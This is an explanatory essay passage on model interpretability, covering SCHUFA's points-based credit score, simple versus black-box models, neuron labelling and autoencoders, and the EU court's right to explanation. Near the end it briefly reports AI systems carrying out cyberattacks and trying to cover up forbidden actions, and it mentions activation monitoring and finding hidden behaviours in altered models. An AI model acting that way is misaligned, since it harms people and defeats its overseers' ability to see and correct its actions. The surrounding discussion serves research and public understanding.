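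SCHUFA used to keep its formula secret, officially to prevent manipulation (Basic Thinking, 2022), but it disclosed the kinds of data that went in. It sorts them into five types: past payment defaults, use of credit, credit activity in the past year, length of credit history, and general data such as date of birth. Sources differ on how many inputs there were. PwC Legal counts about 250 and Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, about 100. BIIA writes that SCHUFA picked the new criteria from 250 possible ones, so PwC Legal's figure may be a count of candidates.

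### Twelve criteria and a sum

On 17 March 2026, the date given in BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*, SCHUFA introduced a score that customers can check for themselves. It runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of the points for twelve criteria. SCHUFA promises that people will be able to calculate it "without any statistical expertise". Seven of the criteria work as follows:

| Criterion | Points | Fewest points | Most points |
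|---|---|---|---|
| Payment disruptions | 100 to 264 | One that the person has just resolved | None |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0 to 117 | Three or more | None |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0 to 99 | Four or more | None or one |
| Time at current address | 0 to 94 | Up to seven months | 20 years or more |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 to 81 | Under six months | 15 years or more |
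| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 to 69 | Under three months | 20 years or more |
| Identity check | 0 to 38 | Not checked | Checked |

The other five are about borrowing: instalment loans taken out in the past 12 months, the longest remaining term of any instalment loan, the status of the person's loans, the age of the newest credit line, and whether the person has a mortgage or has guaranteed someone else's loan. Expatica reports that having no current instalment loan can earn up to 61 points. The maximums in the table add up to 762, which leaves 237 points for these five.

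Some of the terms need a simple definition. A payment disruption is a failure to pay a bill or loan as agreed, and SCHUFA calculates no score until the person has settled the debt. Inquiries from outside banking come from businesses such as online shops and phone companies, for example when somebody buys on account.

Suppose a woman has always paid her bills, has had the same bank account and credit card for ten years, and has lived at one address for 20. SCHUFA knows that a bank has checked her identity, and nobody has made an inquiry about her this year. On the seven criteria in the table she gets

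264 + 117 + 99 + 94 + 74 + 49 + 38 = 735

If she moves to a new flat, the 94 becomes a 0 and her total falls to 641. She can see which criterion lowered her total and by how much. This is more than the loan applicant could learn from p and q, and she doesn't need to understand logarithms or standard deviations.

The table for credit cards is just as easy to read but more surprising. A person with no credit card gets 24 points because, according to SCHUFA, there is no credit risk. If she takes out her first card, she gets 0 points for the first six months, then 14, then 23 after a year. So for more than a year she scores lower than if she had never had a card. The points then rise to 59 in the fifth year and to 74 after ten. Bank contracts follow the same pattern. Somebody without one gets 18 points, while somebody with a new first contract gets 0, rising to 12 after a year.

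### What people objected to

The consumer federation vzbv analysed cases that its members' advice centres recorded between March and May 2026. The cases are detailed descriptions of especially striking complaints, and vzbv states that they cannot show how often such problems occur. People who were content with their new score would have had little reason to visit an advice centre. The analysis is still a useful record of what can go wrong when people can read a model.

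Many of the complaints were about relevance. Four people, for example, understood the criteria well enough to object to them. One asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" Another regularly compared prices and switched providers, and objected to losing points for it. A third, who saw no need for a credit card, wondered why it should be better to live on credit for longer. The fourth, a 22-year-old, complained that the score treated ordinary facts about being young as risk factors.

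Others could not find out why their score had fallen. One man reported that SCHUFA had upgraded him under the old system and that his score dropped sharply under the new one a day later. When people asked for reasons, some received only a general description of the method and others received no answer. The published points let a person reconstruct her new score but did little to explain a fall, because the old score came from a secret formula on a different scale. SCHUFA had told customers that the two scores were not comparable, and PwC Legal gives the example that an old score of 98.5% does not become 985 points.

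A man with more than €300,000 in cash and no debts felt wronged by a score of 695. His misunderstanding is common. *SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a survey for the comparison website Verivox in which only about one person in ten had a mostly correct idea of how SCHUFA assesses creditworthiness. People often wrongly believed that a high income or savings would raise the score. A list of twelve criteria could correct this belief, but only for those who look at it, and most people in the survey had never requested their score.

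SCHUFA has answers to some of the objections. It writes that people who have lived at an address for only a short time are statistically more likely to get into payment difficulties after moving house. It defends the credit card criterion by saying that only time can show whether somebody handles a card responsibly. vzbv notes that SCHUFA says it is working on solutions to the penalty for changing contracts. A consumer centre quoted in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kreditverträge* considers the complaint about youth only partly justified and adds that regional banks take further factors into account.

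### Readable but not intuitive

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas distinguish two problems that the complaints about SCHUFA illustrate. They call a model *inscrutable* if its rules are too numerous or entangled for a person to follow, and *nonintuitive* if a person can follow the rules but cannot see why the features should be related to the outcome.

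The old SCHUFA score was secret, which Selbst and Barocas treat as a separate problem from inscrutability and nonintuitiveness. With 100 or more inputs, it would probably have been inscrutable even if SCHUFA had published it. The new score is neither secret nor inscrutable, but the effect of moving house is nonintuitive to the person who asked about his flat, much as the missing dates of birth were to the child-welfare screener. Zytek and colleagues would call the moving-house feature understandable but not meaningful.

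Selbst and Barocas argue that disclosure rules mostly address the first problem. Since 20 November 2026, for example, Germany has required disclosure of the factors that most influence a SCHUFA score. People usually want an explanation so they can judge whether a decision was justified, which they do by comparing the rule with their own sense of what matters. If the rule matches nothing they know, seeing it doesn't help them judge. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to also document how they built a model, including what they decided at each stage and why.

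This matters because a nonintuitive rule can be right, wrong or somewhere in between. The rule that asthma lowered the risk of death from pneumonia accurately summarized the data but would have been dangerous to act on. SCHUFA's rule about addresses might reflect a real connection, for instance if people often move after getting divorced or losing a job. It might also partly stand in for age, since young people move more often. The old scores could use a person's date of birth. None of the twelve new criteria is age, but four measure how long ago something began. Somebody who got her first credit card at 18 can't have the full 81 points before she is 33.

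SCHUFA says that people who have moved recently default more often, but that doesn't show which explanation is correct. A reader would also need to know whether this is true among people of the same age and payment history, and how much less accurate the score would be without the criterion. That information would be harder to understand than a table of points, but an auditor or a consumer federation could use it on behalf of people who can't.

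Intuition can also lead people to accept a rule too readily. Few people would question a rule that gives more points for a longer relationship with a bank, because they can easily think of a reason for it. But a plausible reason isn't evidence that the rule is accurate or fair, so a model made only of intuitive features might get less scrutiny than it deserves.

### The case for simple models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of building models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that, contrary to common belief, a more readable model need not be less accurate. She writes that when the data are structured and the features meaningful, complex methods such as neural networks and simple ones such as logistic regression often don't differ significantly in accuracy.

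Rudin argues that comparisons of algorithms usually hold the dataset fixed, but in practice a developer looks at the results, finds problems in the data and tries again. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid from records that included repair tickets and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the results and reprocessing the data, which exposed errors and false assumptions. Its most accurate models were small and had meaningful features. If this project is typical, readability can improve accuracy.

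Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that a model with three rules is equally accurate:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
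- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

The simple model predicts that nobody else will be arrested. It also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical errors. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) contain at least one mistake.

The comparison is a little less impressive than it sounds, because both models are right only about two-thirds of the time. The extra factors in COMPAS added little, perhaps because arrests are hard to predict from any data of this kind. The three rules also have the same weakness as SCHUFA's points. A young man would immediately understand the first one well enough to know what to object to, and he might well object that the court should not hold his age and sex against him.

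Rudin also argues that explanations of a black box must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. This is a good objection to explaining one model with a second that imitates it. It doesn't apply to converting the weights on p and q back into weights on card use and income, because the conversion leaves every prediction unchanged.

Rudin's claim about accuracy also depends on having "meaningful features". Lipton complained that simple models need heavily engineered inputs to compete. Rudin accepts that somebody has to construct the features, but thinks developers can usually construct meaningful ones if they are willing to do the work. The two therefore disagree mainly about how often this is possible.

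### The FICO challenge

A 2018 competition tested this on lending. FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit scores, released anonymised records of about 10,000 people who had applied for a line of credit secured on their homes. Each record had 23 features, such as the number of months since the last missed payment. Competitors had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind within two years, and explain the predictions. Rudin and Radin (2019) recall in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* that the organisers expected teams to build a black box and then explain it.

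Rudin's team built a readable model instead, which Chen, Lin, Rudin and colleagues (2018) describe in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*. They sorted the 23 features into ten groups, such as delinquency and inquiries. The model works in two layers. In the first, each feature earns points according to the range it falls in, and the model adds up the points within a group and converts the sum, s, into a risk between 0 and 1:

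group risk = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The second layer multiplies each group's risk by a weight, adds up the results and applies the same formula to get the overall risk. For example, if an applicant's delinquency points came to 1.1, her delinquency risk would be 0.75. With a weight of 2, that group would add 1.5 to her log-odds of falling behind.

The team reported that this model was as accurate as neural networks on the same data. Grouping the features makes the model easier to read without hiding much, since an applicant who learns that delinquency was her main problem can open that group and see which missed payment was responsible. The driver who learned only that "personal information" had raised her insurance risk had no further detail to examine.

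The result supports Rudin, but the data made the task easier. The features were summaries that credit experts had already designed, such as the percentage of accounts on which a person had never fallen behind, so the competition didn't show that a readable model can match a neural network on raw transactions. One of the ten groups contained only one feature, "external risk estimate", which itself summarizes other risk markers. An applicant who found this at the top of her list would be little better off than with the principal component q, because she could see the model's weights but not how that feature was calculated.

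### What familiar features cost

More recent results suggest that using familiar features often lowers accuracy only slightly. Poretschkin's scorecard was almost as accurate with round numbers for income, and the smoking model that Rossberg and colleagues built from more familiar features was about as accurate as the original.

Restricting a model to familiar features can lose much more accuracy when the useful information is spread over a long record. The large neural network that predicted liver cancer from health records in 2025 was far more accurate than the tree-based models. Those models were not readable either, so readability does not fully explain the gap, but there is no obvious reason a points table would have done better. A hospital that refused to use the network would miss cancers the network could have found. The choice is less clear for breast cancer, where the gap was much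 smaller.

Burakov's 2026 work on bank customers falls in between. Adding the network's output and some simpler data to the developers' hand-made features improved predictions slightly, so those features had apparently missed a little of the information in the transactions.

The effect of SCHUFA's redesign on accuracy is harder to determine. SCHUFA explains that the previous scores dated from 2016, that consumers' behaviour has changed since then, and that people want more control over their data. Its explanation does not compare how well the old and new scores predict defaults. Newer data should have improved accuracy, and giving less weight to inquiries might have too. Inquiries make up about 20% of the new score, down from 40% of the old score for banks, partly because comparison websites had been triggering so many of them.

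The form of the new score probably has some drawbacks. A five-year-old credit card and a nine-year-old one both earn 59 points, but the older card will earn 74 a day after it turns ten. Because the score is a simple sum, one criterion also can't change the effect of another. The woman in the example loses 94 points for moving house despite her ten years with the same bank, and she would lose just as many if she had opened her account last month. A more complex model could learn that a move is a worse sign for some people than for others, if that is true, but then no single table could show how much a move lowers the score.

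SCHUFA is also replacing several specialised scores with a general one. It used to calculate a separate score for each industry because the chance of default differs between industries, as Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg explains. According to Hesse, the new score will replace six of these industry scores by the end of 2028.

SCHUFA's standard score, which adds up twelve numbers, has not replaced all its other scores. In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* revealed that SCHUFA had been selling banks a separate mortgage score since the summer of 2025. Hesse reports that banks request it about 300 times a week, and that some large customers can also buy data from a pool of 40 criteria. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) criticises how SCHUFA handled this but defends the banks'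 need for other models, since a bank should not assess a €500,000 mortgage in the same way as a €5,000 loan. The mortgage score could in principle be as readable as the standard one, but for now a person refused a mortgage may add up her twelve numbers correctly and get a score that does not explain the refusal.

### Gaming

SCHUFA used to justify keeping its formula secret by saying that people would manipulate it if they knew it. Now that the formula is public, the worry remains that people will change a feature without changing the risk it is supposed to measure. For example, a woman whose only credit card is 15 years old gets 81 points for it. If she cancels it, she will drop to 24 points once SCHUFA stops counting the card, so she has a reason to keep paying the annual fee even if she never uses the card. If many people did this, the age of a card would gradually become a worse guide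 to how they handle credit.

In some of vzbv's cases, people said they felt forced to consider the score before switching providers or signing a contract, which suggests that people have begun to adjust their behavior to it. It is unclear whether this makes the score less accurate, but it could cost them money, for instance if they stay with a bank that charges high fees. Other changes would be welcome to everyone, as when a person becomes a safer customer by paying her bills on time to protect her 264 points.

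Developers can protect a published model by choosing features that are hard to fake, and SCHUFA's are fairly good in this respect. Up to 244 of the 999 points depend on the age of a credit card, a bank contract or an address, and nobody can quickly acquire a 15-year-old card or 20 years at one address. But these features are also slow to improve. The 22-year-old can see exactly where he is losing points, yet he can gain points on these three criteria only by staying where he is and waiting.

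## Is the problem the same for features that a neural network learns?

A developer who engineers a feature knows how she made it, and with enough time she could explain even the principal component q to a loan applicant. A neural network also computes features from its inputs, but training determines what they are, so at first nobody knows what they stand for.

### How a network makes its own features

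The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative result with zero. Suppose a lender trains a small network on card use (u) and income (v), the two standardised features in the loan example, and one of its neurons turns out to be

h = max(0, u − v − 1)

For the applicant with u = 1.0 and v = −0.8, h is 0.8, and for an average borrower it is 0. The number h is a latent feature, and an economist might guess that it measures financial strain above some threshold. In a deep network, each later layer combines many numbers like h from the layer before it into new features. A formula for these features in terms of card use and income soon becomes too long to help anyone.

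Language models do the same with text. They split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Each layer adds to a running total called the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron's contribution is one fixed list of numbers multiplied by how active the neuron is.

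Many of these models are formally transparent. Anyone can download Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has about eight billion weights, and reproduce every step of its calculations. Each token takes roughly one multiplication per weight, so a person doing one multiplication per second without a break would need about 250 years to produce one token.

Speed isn't the only obstacle to understanding a network. Researchers already have the exact calculation and don't consider it enough, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point out in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They compare this to neuroscience, where scientists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system and still can't explain the worm from the map. Open weights are like the housing model with columns labelled x1, x2 and x3, except that researchers have to work out the key to latent features themselves,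 while the housing developer could publish one.

### Why one neuron can have several meanings

Early attempts to write such a key one neuron at a time went badly. The best-known problem was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons. Suppose a layer has only two numbers with which to record three concepts:

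cat = (1, 0)  car = (−0.5, 0.87)  tax = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number is −0.5 for both cars and taxes, so it has no single meaning. Later layers can still tell the concepts apart if only one is present at a time. If a cat and a car appear together, their numbers add up to (0.5, 0.87), and both concepts register at half strength.

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to separate such mixtures. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a list of activations, x, as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

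x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed list of numbers, and each a shows how active that entry is. The autoencoder is trained to make the two sides match closely with as few active entries as possible. In the example, it could learn the three concepts as its entries and rewrite (−0.5, 0.87) as 1 × car.

This translation is inexact, unlike converting the weights on p and q back into weights on card use and income. EleutherAI's *Generating text using NL to simulate activations* notes that sparse autoencoders cannot perfectly reconstruct a model's activations. Their dictionaries can also have unpredictable gaps, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Somebody still has to work out what each dictionary entry means.

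In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this detour is mostly unnecessary. Cammarata had worked on the image model in which researchers first described superposition, and now blames its mixed neurons on design flaws in the later layers and on weak tools for studying them. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after Cammarata retrained the model with a better design and the same size and data. In smaller versions, the neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated things.

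In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects concepts to be packed together in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If so, researchers could name what the neurons represent more easily than what the residual stream represents, where the neurons' outputs are added together.

### Naming the features and testing the names

To name a neuron or a dictionary entry, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most, then ask a person or a language model to describe what those inputs have in common. They test the description by checking what someone can predict from it alone. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used several such tests, including detection (picking out the passages that activate the neuron), simulation (predicting how active it will be) and input synthesis (writing new text that should activate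 it). EleutherAI describes a harder test, in which researchers replace the real activations with ones predicted from the descriptions and check whether the model behaves as before. If it does, the model could in principle be rewritten in readable terms.

The reported figures for neuron interpretability have improved greatly since 2023. Cammarata recalls that in that year the typical neuron in a small Anthropic model scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project the same year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function, 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Shone and Dunlap (2026),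 in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Cammarata's 90% depends on what counts as one function and on how many weak activations are included. A neuron can also have one function and a bad label. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have unrelated functions because the labelling tool looked only at the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description is based on what activates the neuron and does not mention John, so someone relying on it would know when the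 neuron was active but not what it did.

Even with perfect labels, an explanation could be too long to understand. Tigges and colleagues kept only the most active 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer of one model, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%. At 320 per layer, a model with 40 layers would still need 12,800 labels to account for one token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons, compared with 37.9% for the smallest, but this was about twenty times as many neurons. Lipton's objection to linear models with ten thousand features applies here too.

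Researchers can still use the labels without reading all of them. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons partly by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained for the task. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. These were open models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's work but notes that outsiders cannot tell whether the techniques apply to leading laboratories' closed models.

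### Forcing a network to use human concepts

A developer can choose the names of features before training instead of naming latent features afterwards. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first predicts a set of concepts that people have labelled in the training data, and then bases its final prediction on those concepts alone. A doctor who sees that the model has wrongly recorded "anxiety" for a patient can correct the entry and get a new prediction.

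However, a black box still determines which patients have "anxiety". It might rely on a misleading correlation, and a doctor who trusted the label would then misread the rest of the model. *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) therefore defines each concept as a visible list of codes from the medical record. A patient has the concept if any code on the list appears in her record, and a logistic regression makes the prediction from the concepts.

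The doctor starts each list with one obvious code, such as "generalized anxiety". The program then uses her earlier answers to propose codes that she seems likely to accept and that would improve predictions. She would probably accept lorazepam, a drug for anxiety, but reject "other insomnia", even if it made the model more accurate. Anyone can read which codes went into the concept, which avoids the problem of the "socioeconomic factors" feature that could conceal race. The method needed far less feedback than the alternatives and predicted about as well, but Lage and Doshi-Velez simulated the doctors' answers. Real doctors might disagree about the lists or find them tedious to check.

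We also don't know how many concepts people can handle. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) found that the datasets researchers use to define concepts contain more concepts than people use, and that different datasets can lead to inconsistent conclusions about the same model. In the alien experiments, even a few new concepts slowed people down. A network limited to a few familiar concepts might be readable, but it would lose any useful information those concepts don't capture.

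### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

That loss matters most when a network has learned something people don't know. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract its concepts and teach them to four grandmasters who had each won some kind of world title.

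The researchers looked for directions in the network's activations, like the vectors d in an autoencoder's dictionary, that were associated with particular plans. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI system by example and the activations from AlphaZero's games captured it better than those from human games did. They then chose chess positions that illustrated each concept.

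The experiment had three phases. The grandmasters first chose moves in a set of positions, then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's continuation, and finally chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Each phase covered three or four concepts, with four positions for each. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's moves | Afterwards, in new positions |
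|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from 13 correct moves out of 52 to 24. But the smallest improvement was a single position, and no comparison group tried both sets without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The second set may have been easier, or the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for unnatural moves.

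Their comments suggest that they learned more than that. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the good one. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for a queen sacrifice to work later. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" and explained what the pawn move changed. This player found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four positions for that concept, and two out of four in the last phase.

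The study comes close to Michie's standard of a program that teaches people what it has learned, although the researchers didn't check how much the grandmasters would have learned by studying the positions alone. It also shows how much the reader's expertise can matter. Schut and colleagues chose champions because the concepts were more likely to be just beyond what champions already knew. They didn't name the concepts and relied on the players to see the pattern. Loan applicants have no comparable expertise, and few would study a dozen other people's applications to understand one refusal.

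### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people will eventually need names for such concepts, and that the names should be new. Researchers who found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative called it the "sentiment neuron". A familiar word like this encourages readers to assume that the network's concept is the same as theirs. A new word reminds them that it probably isn't, and can also be shorter than a full description and combine with other words in a sentence.

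Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can already describe any concept with existing words, but they answer this objection by saying that we would communicate very badly if we had to describe a house each time instead of using the word. They also disagree with the objection that the concepts of people and machines will converge as models improve. They think the gap is more likely to widen, since a system that surpasses people must be doing something people do not yet know how to do.

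They tested the idea by adding an artificial word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model, and training only the numbers that represent the word. One new word meant roughly "give varied answers". When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. With the new word in the prompt, the guesses varied much more.

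That experiment taught the model a human concept. In the reverse direction, the researchers trained a word to stand for what Gemma itself rates as a good answer. Gemma gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested as "extremely good" in this new sense, and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely *not* good". The researchers read the answers and saw that Gemma rated effusive writing highly and refusals poorly. But they did not test whether anyone else could learn the word and predict which answers it fitted.

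Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can have a name for a concept without understanding it. Still, people do learn technical words, such as horsepower, if they use them often enough.

### Turning activations into sentences

Other researchers try to spare the reader this work by having a language model describe activations in ordinary sentences. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, need no correct answers to learn from. One copy of a model turns a list of activations into a short text, and a second copy tries to recover the activations from the text. The researchers train both to reduce the error. They measure success by

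1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Anthropic's systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The texts have helped researchers solve problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. The texts mentioned that language long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect the training data. They found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. In a separate test, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a text about a half-finished poem, converted the edited text back into activations and inserted the change into the model. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match.

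The texts also contain many false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for one model, 64% of statements about the theme of a passage were accurate, but only 28% about people or other entities and 24% about details. The researchers trained autoencoders on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Training normally begins with Claude's guesses about what the model is representing. When the researchers told Claude to make false guesses instead, the finished system recovered activations almost as well (0.68 against 0.70), although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. One possible reason is that the texts usually quote the latest token correctly, which may be enough to recover much of the activation. A larger model might do better, but good recovery doesn't guarantee true statements.

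Even these figures cover only statements that people can check against the passage, and nobody can directly check a statement such as "the model suspects it is being tested." Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely on themes more than details, give more weight to statements that recur over several tokens, and confirm important findings by other methods.

In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey explains that as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, people may become less able to catch problems by reading what models write, so monitoring activations directly becomes more urgent. AI systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions,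 and researchers need to find out why. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

So far, turning activations into text has mainly benefited researchers who can check the results. When Anthropic tested whether the texts help an auditor find out why a model misbehaves, the auditors were AI agents. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* offers the public a demonstration on several open models, but did not test what people conclude from it. They may well find these texts harder to judge than a list of unlabelled numbers, because nobody would think they understood the numbers.

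## Does the law accept a formula as an explanation?

Under the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. The GDPR doesn't define "meaningful". The leading interpretation is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 judgment by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. In 2023 the court had held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily.

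### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). When CK asked how D&B had reached this assessment, D&B gave her a score that implied very good credit standing and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

That phrase could mean almost anything, because a weight can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of its feature. Suppose the weights on card use and income in the loan model were the same size. Using another 20% of the credit limit would then add as much risk as a 39% fall in income, because each change is one unit of its standardised feature. If card use were instead measured in percentage points and income in dollars, equal weights would mean that one more point of card use added as much risk as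 losing one dollar of income.

An Austrian court decided in 2019 that D&B had not told CK enough. D&B sent her nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the decision found that it had already done its duty. CK challenged this before the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to disclose. The expert's minimum list was:

- the personal data that went into each "factor", such as her date of birth, address and sex
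- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value D&B had given her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

CK could have used this list to recalculate her own score. She would have needed the intervals as much as the formula, just as the loan applicant needed the ranges in her scorecard.

But a company could send a formula it hadn't used, so the expert also wanted D&B to hand over the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. The Vienna court had reason to be suspicious, because the information sent to CK made her look like a good customer, yet the phone company had treated her as a bad one. The court asked the Court of Justice in Luxembourg what an answer must contain, whether CK must be able to check it, and what happens if it includes trade secrets (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022).

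### Two senses of "meaningful"

The CJEU began by comparing translations of "meaningful information" in the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use a word for "useful", the Romanian version "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions "important". In English and German, the word can mean that the information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The court decided that these meanings complement each other, so a company can't choose the one that suits it. If a lender published the weights on the principal components p and q, the information would be valuable to an auditor but unintelligible to an applicant. An applicant could understand the statement "We considered your finances" but would learn nothing useful from it.

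The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and put their side of the case. The court held that the main purpose of the information is to let them do so effectively. People can't argue effectively with a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. The court concluded that the GDPR contains "a genuine right to an explanation", whose existence legal scholars had disputed for years.

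According to the court, a company does not meet its duty by sending "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by describing every step of the calculation in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Formal transparency therefore doesn't satisfy the GDPR. Nor can a company refuse to explain its model because the calculation is complex. For example, a bank that uses a neural network can't just send its customers the weights. It has to find a simple way to convey the reasoning or the criteria, though not necessarily the whole algorithm.

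The court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like telling the loan applicant that her predicted risk would have been lower with a card balance of $900 instead of $1,500. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law, describes this as a good method.

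A counterfactual may not always serve the purpose the court described. The applicant could use that sentence to object that she never owed $1,500, but not to object to the lender using her postcode, because the sentence doesn't show whether the lender did. The court also requires that people be able to understand which of their data a company used. Meeting that requirement would fill this gap, so a counterfactual probably works best alongside a list of the data.

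### What the court left open about engineered features

The judgment refers to personal data and results, but not to the model-ready features in between. In the loan example, the personal data are the applicant's card balance, credit limit and income. A lender whose model uses p and q could apparently comply by explaining its decision in terms of these three facts, without mentioning p or q. That would also be the better explanation for most applicants.

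Cases are harder when the engineered feature is the real reason for the decision. For example, a lender might replace each postcode with the default rate of past borrowers there. The lender could truthfully tell an applicant that a different postcode would have changed the result, without revealing that it judged her by other borrowers' defaults, which she would most want to contest.

The judgment can be read either way on this. It requires companies to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", which seems to include replacing a postcode with a default rate. But when the court describes what people must be able to understand, it mentions only *which* of their data the company used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". Those words would settle the postcode case in the applicant's favour, but the press release is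 not binding.

The court also didn't explain when a formula becomes complex. SCHUFA's sum of twelve numbers presumably isn't complex. The loan model has only two features, but it may still be complex for most borrowers, who have never heard of log-odds. The answer depends on how much the reader knows, and the court refers only to "the data subject", who could be anyone from a statistician to a teenager. *Verbrauchergerechtes Scoring*, a report by the SVRV, a council that advises the German government on consumer policy, proposes using the average consumer as the standard. It adds that if a score is too complex for individuals to follow, consumer organisations must at least be able to follow it.

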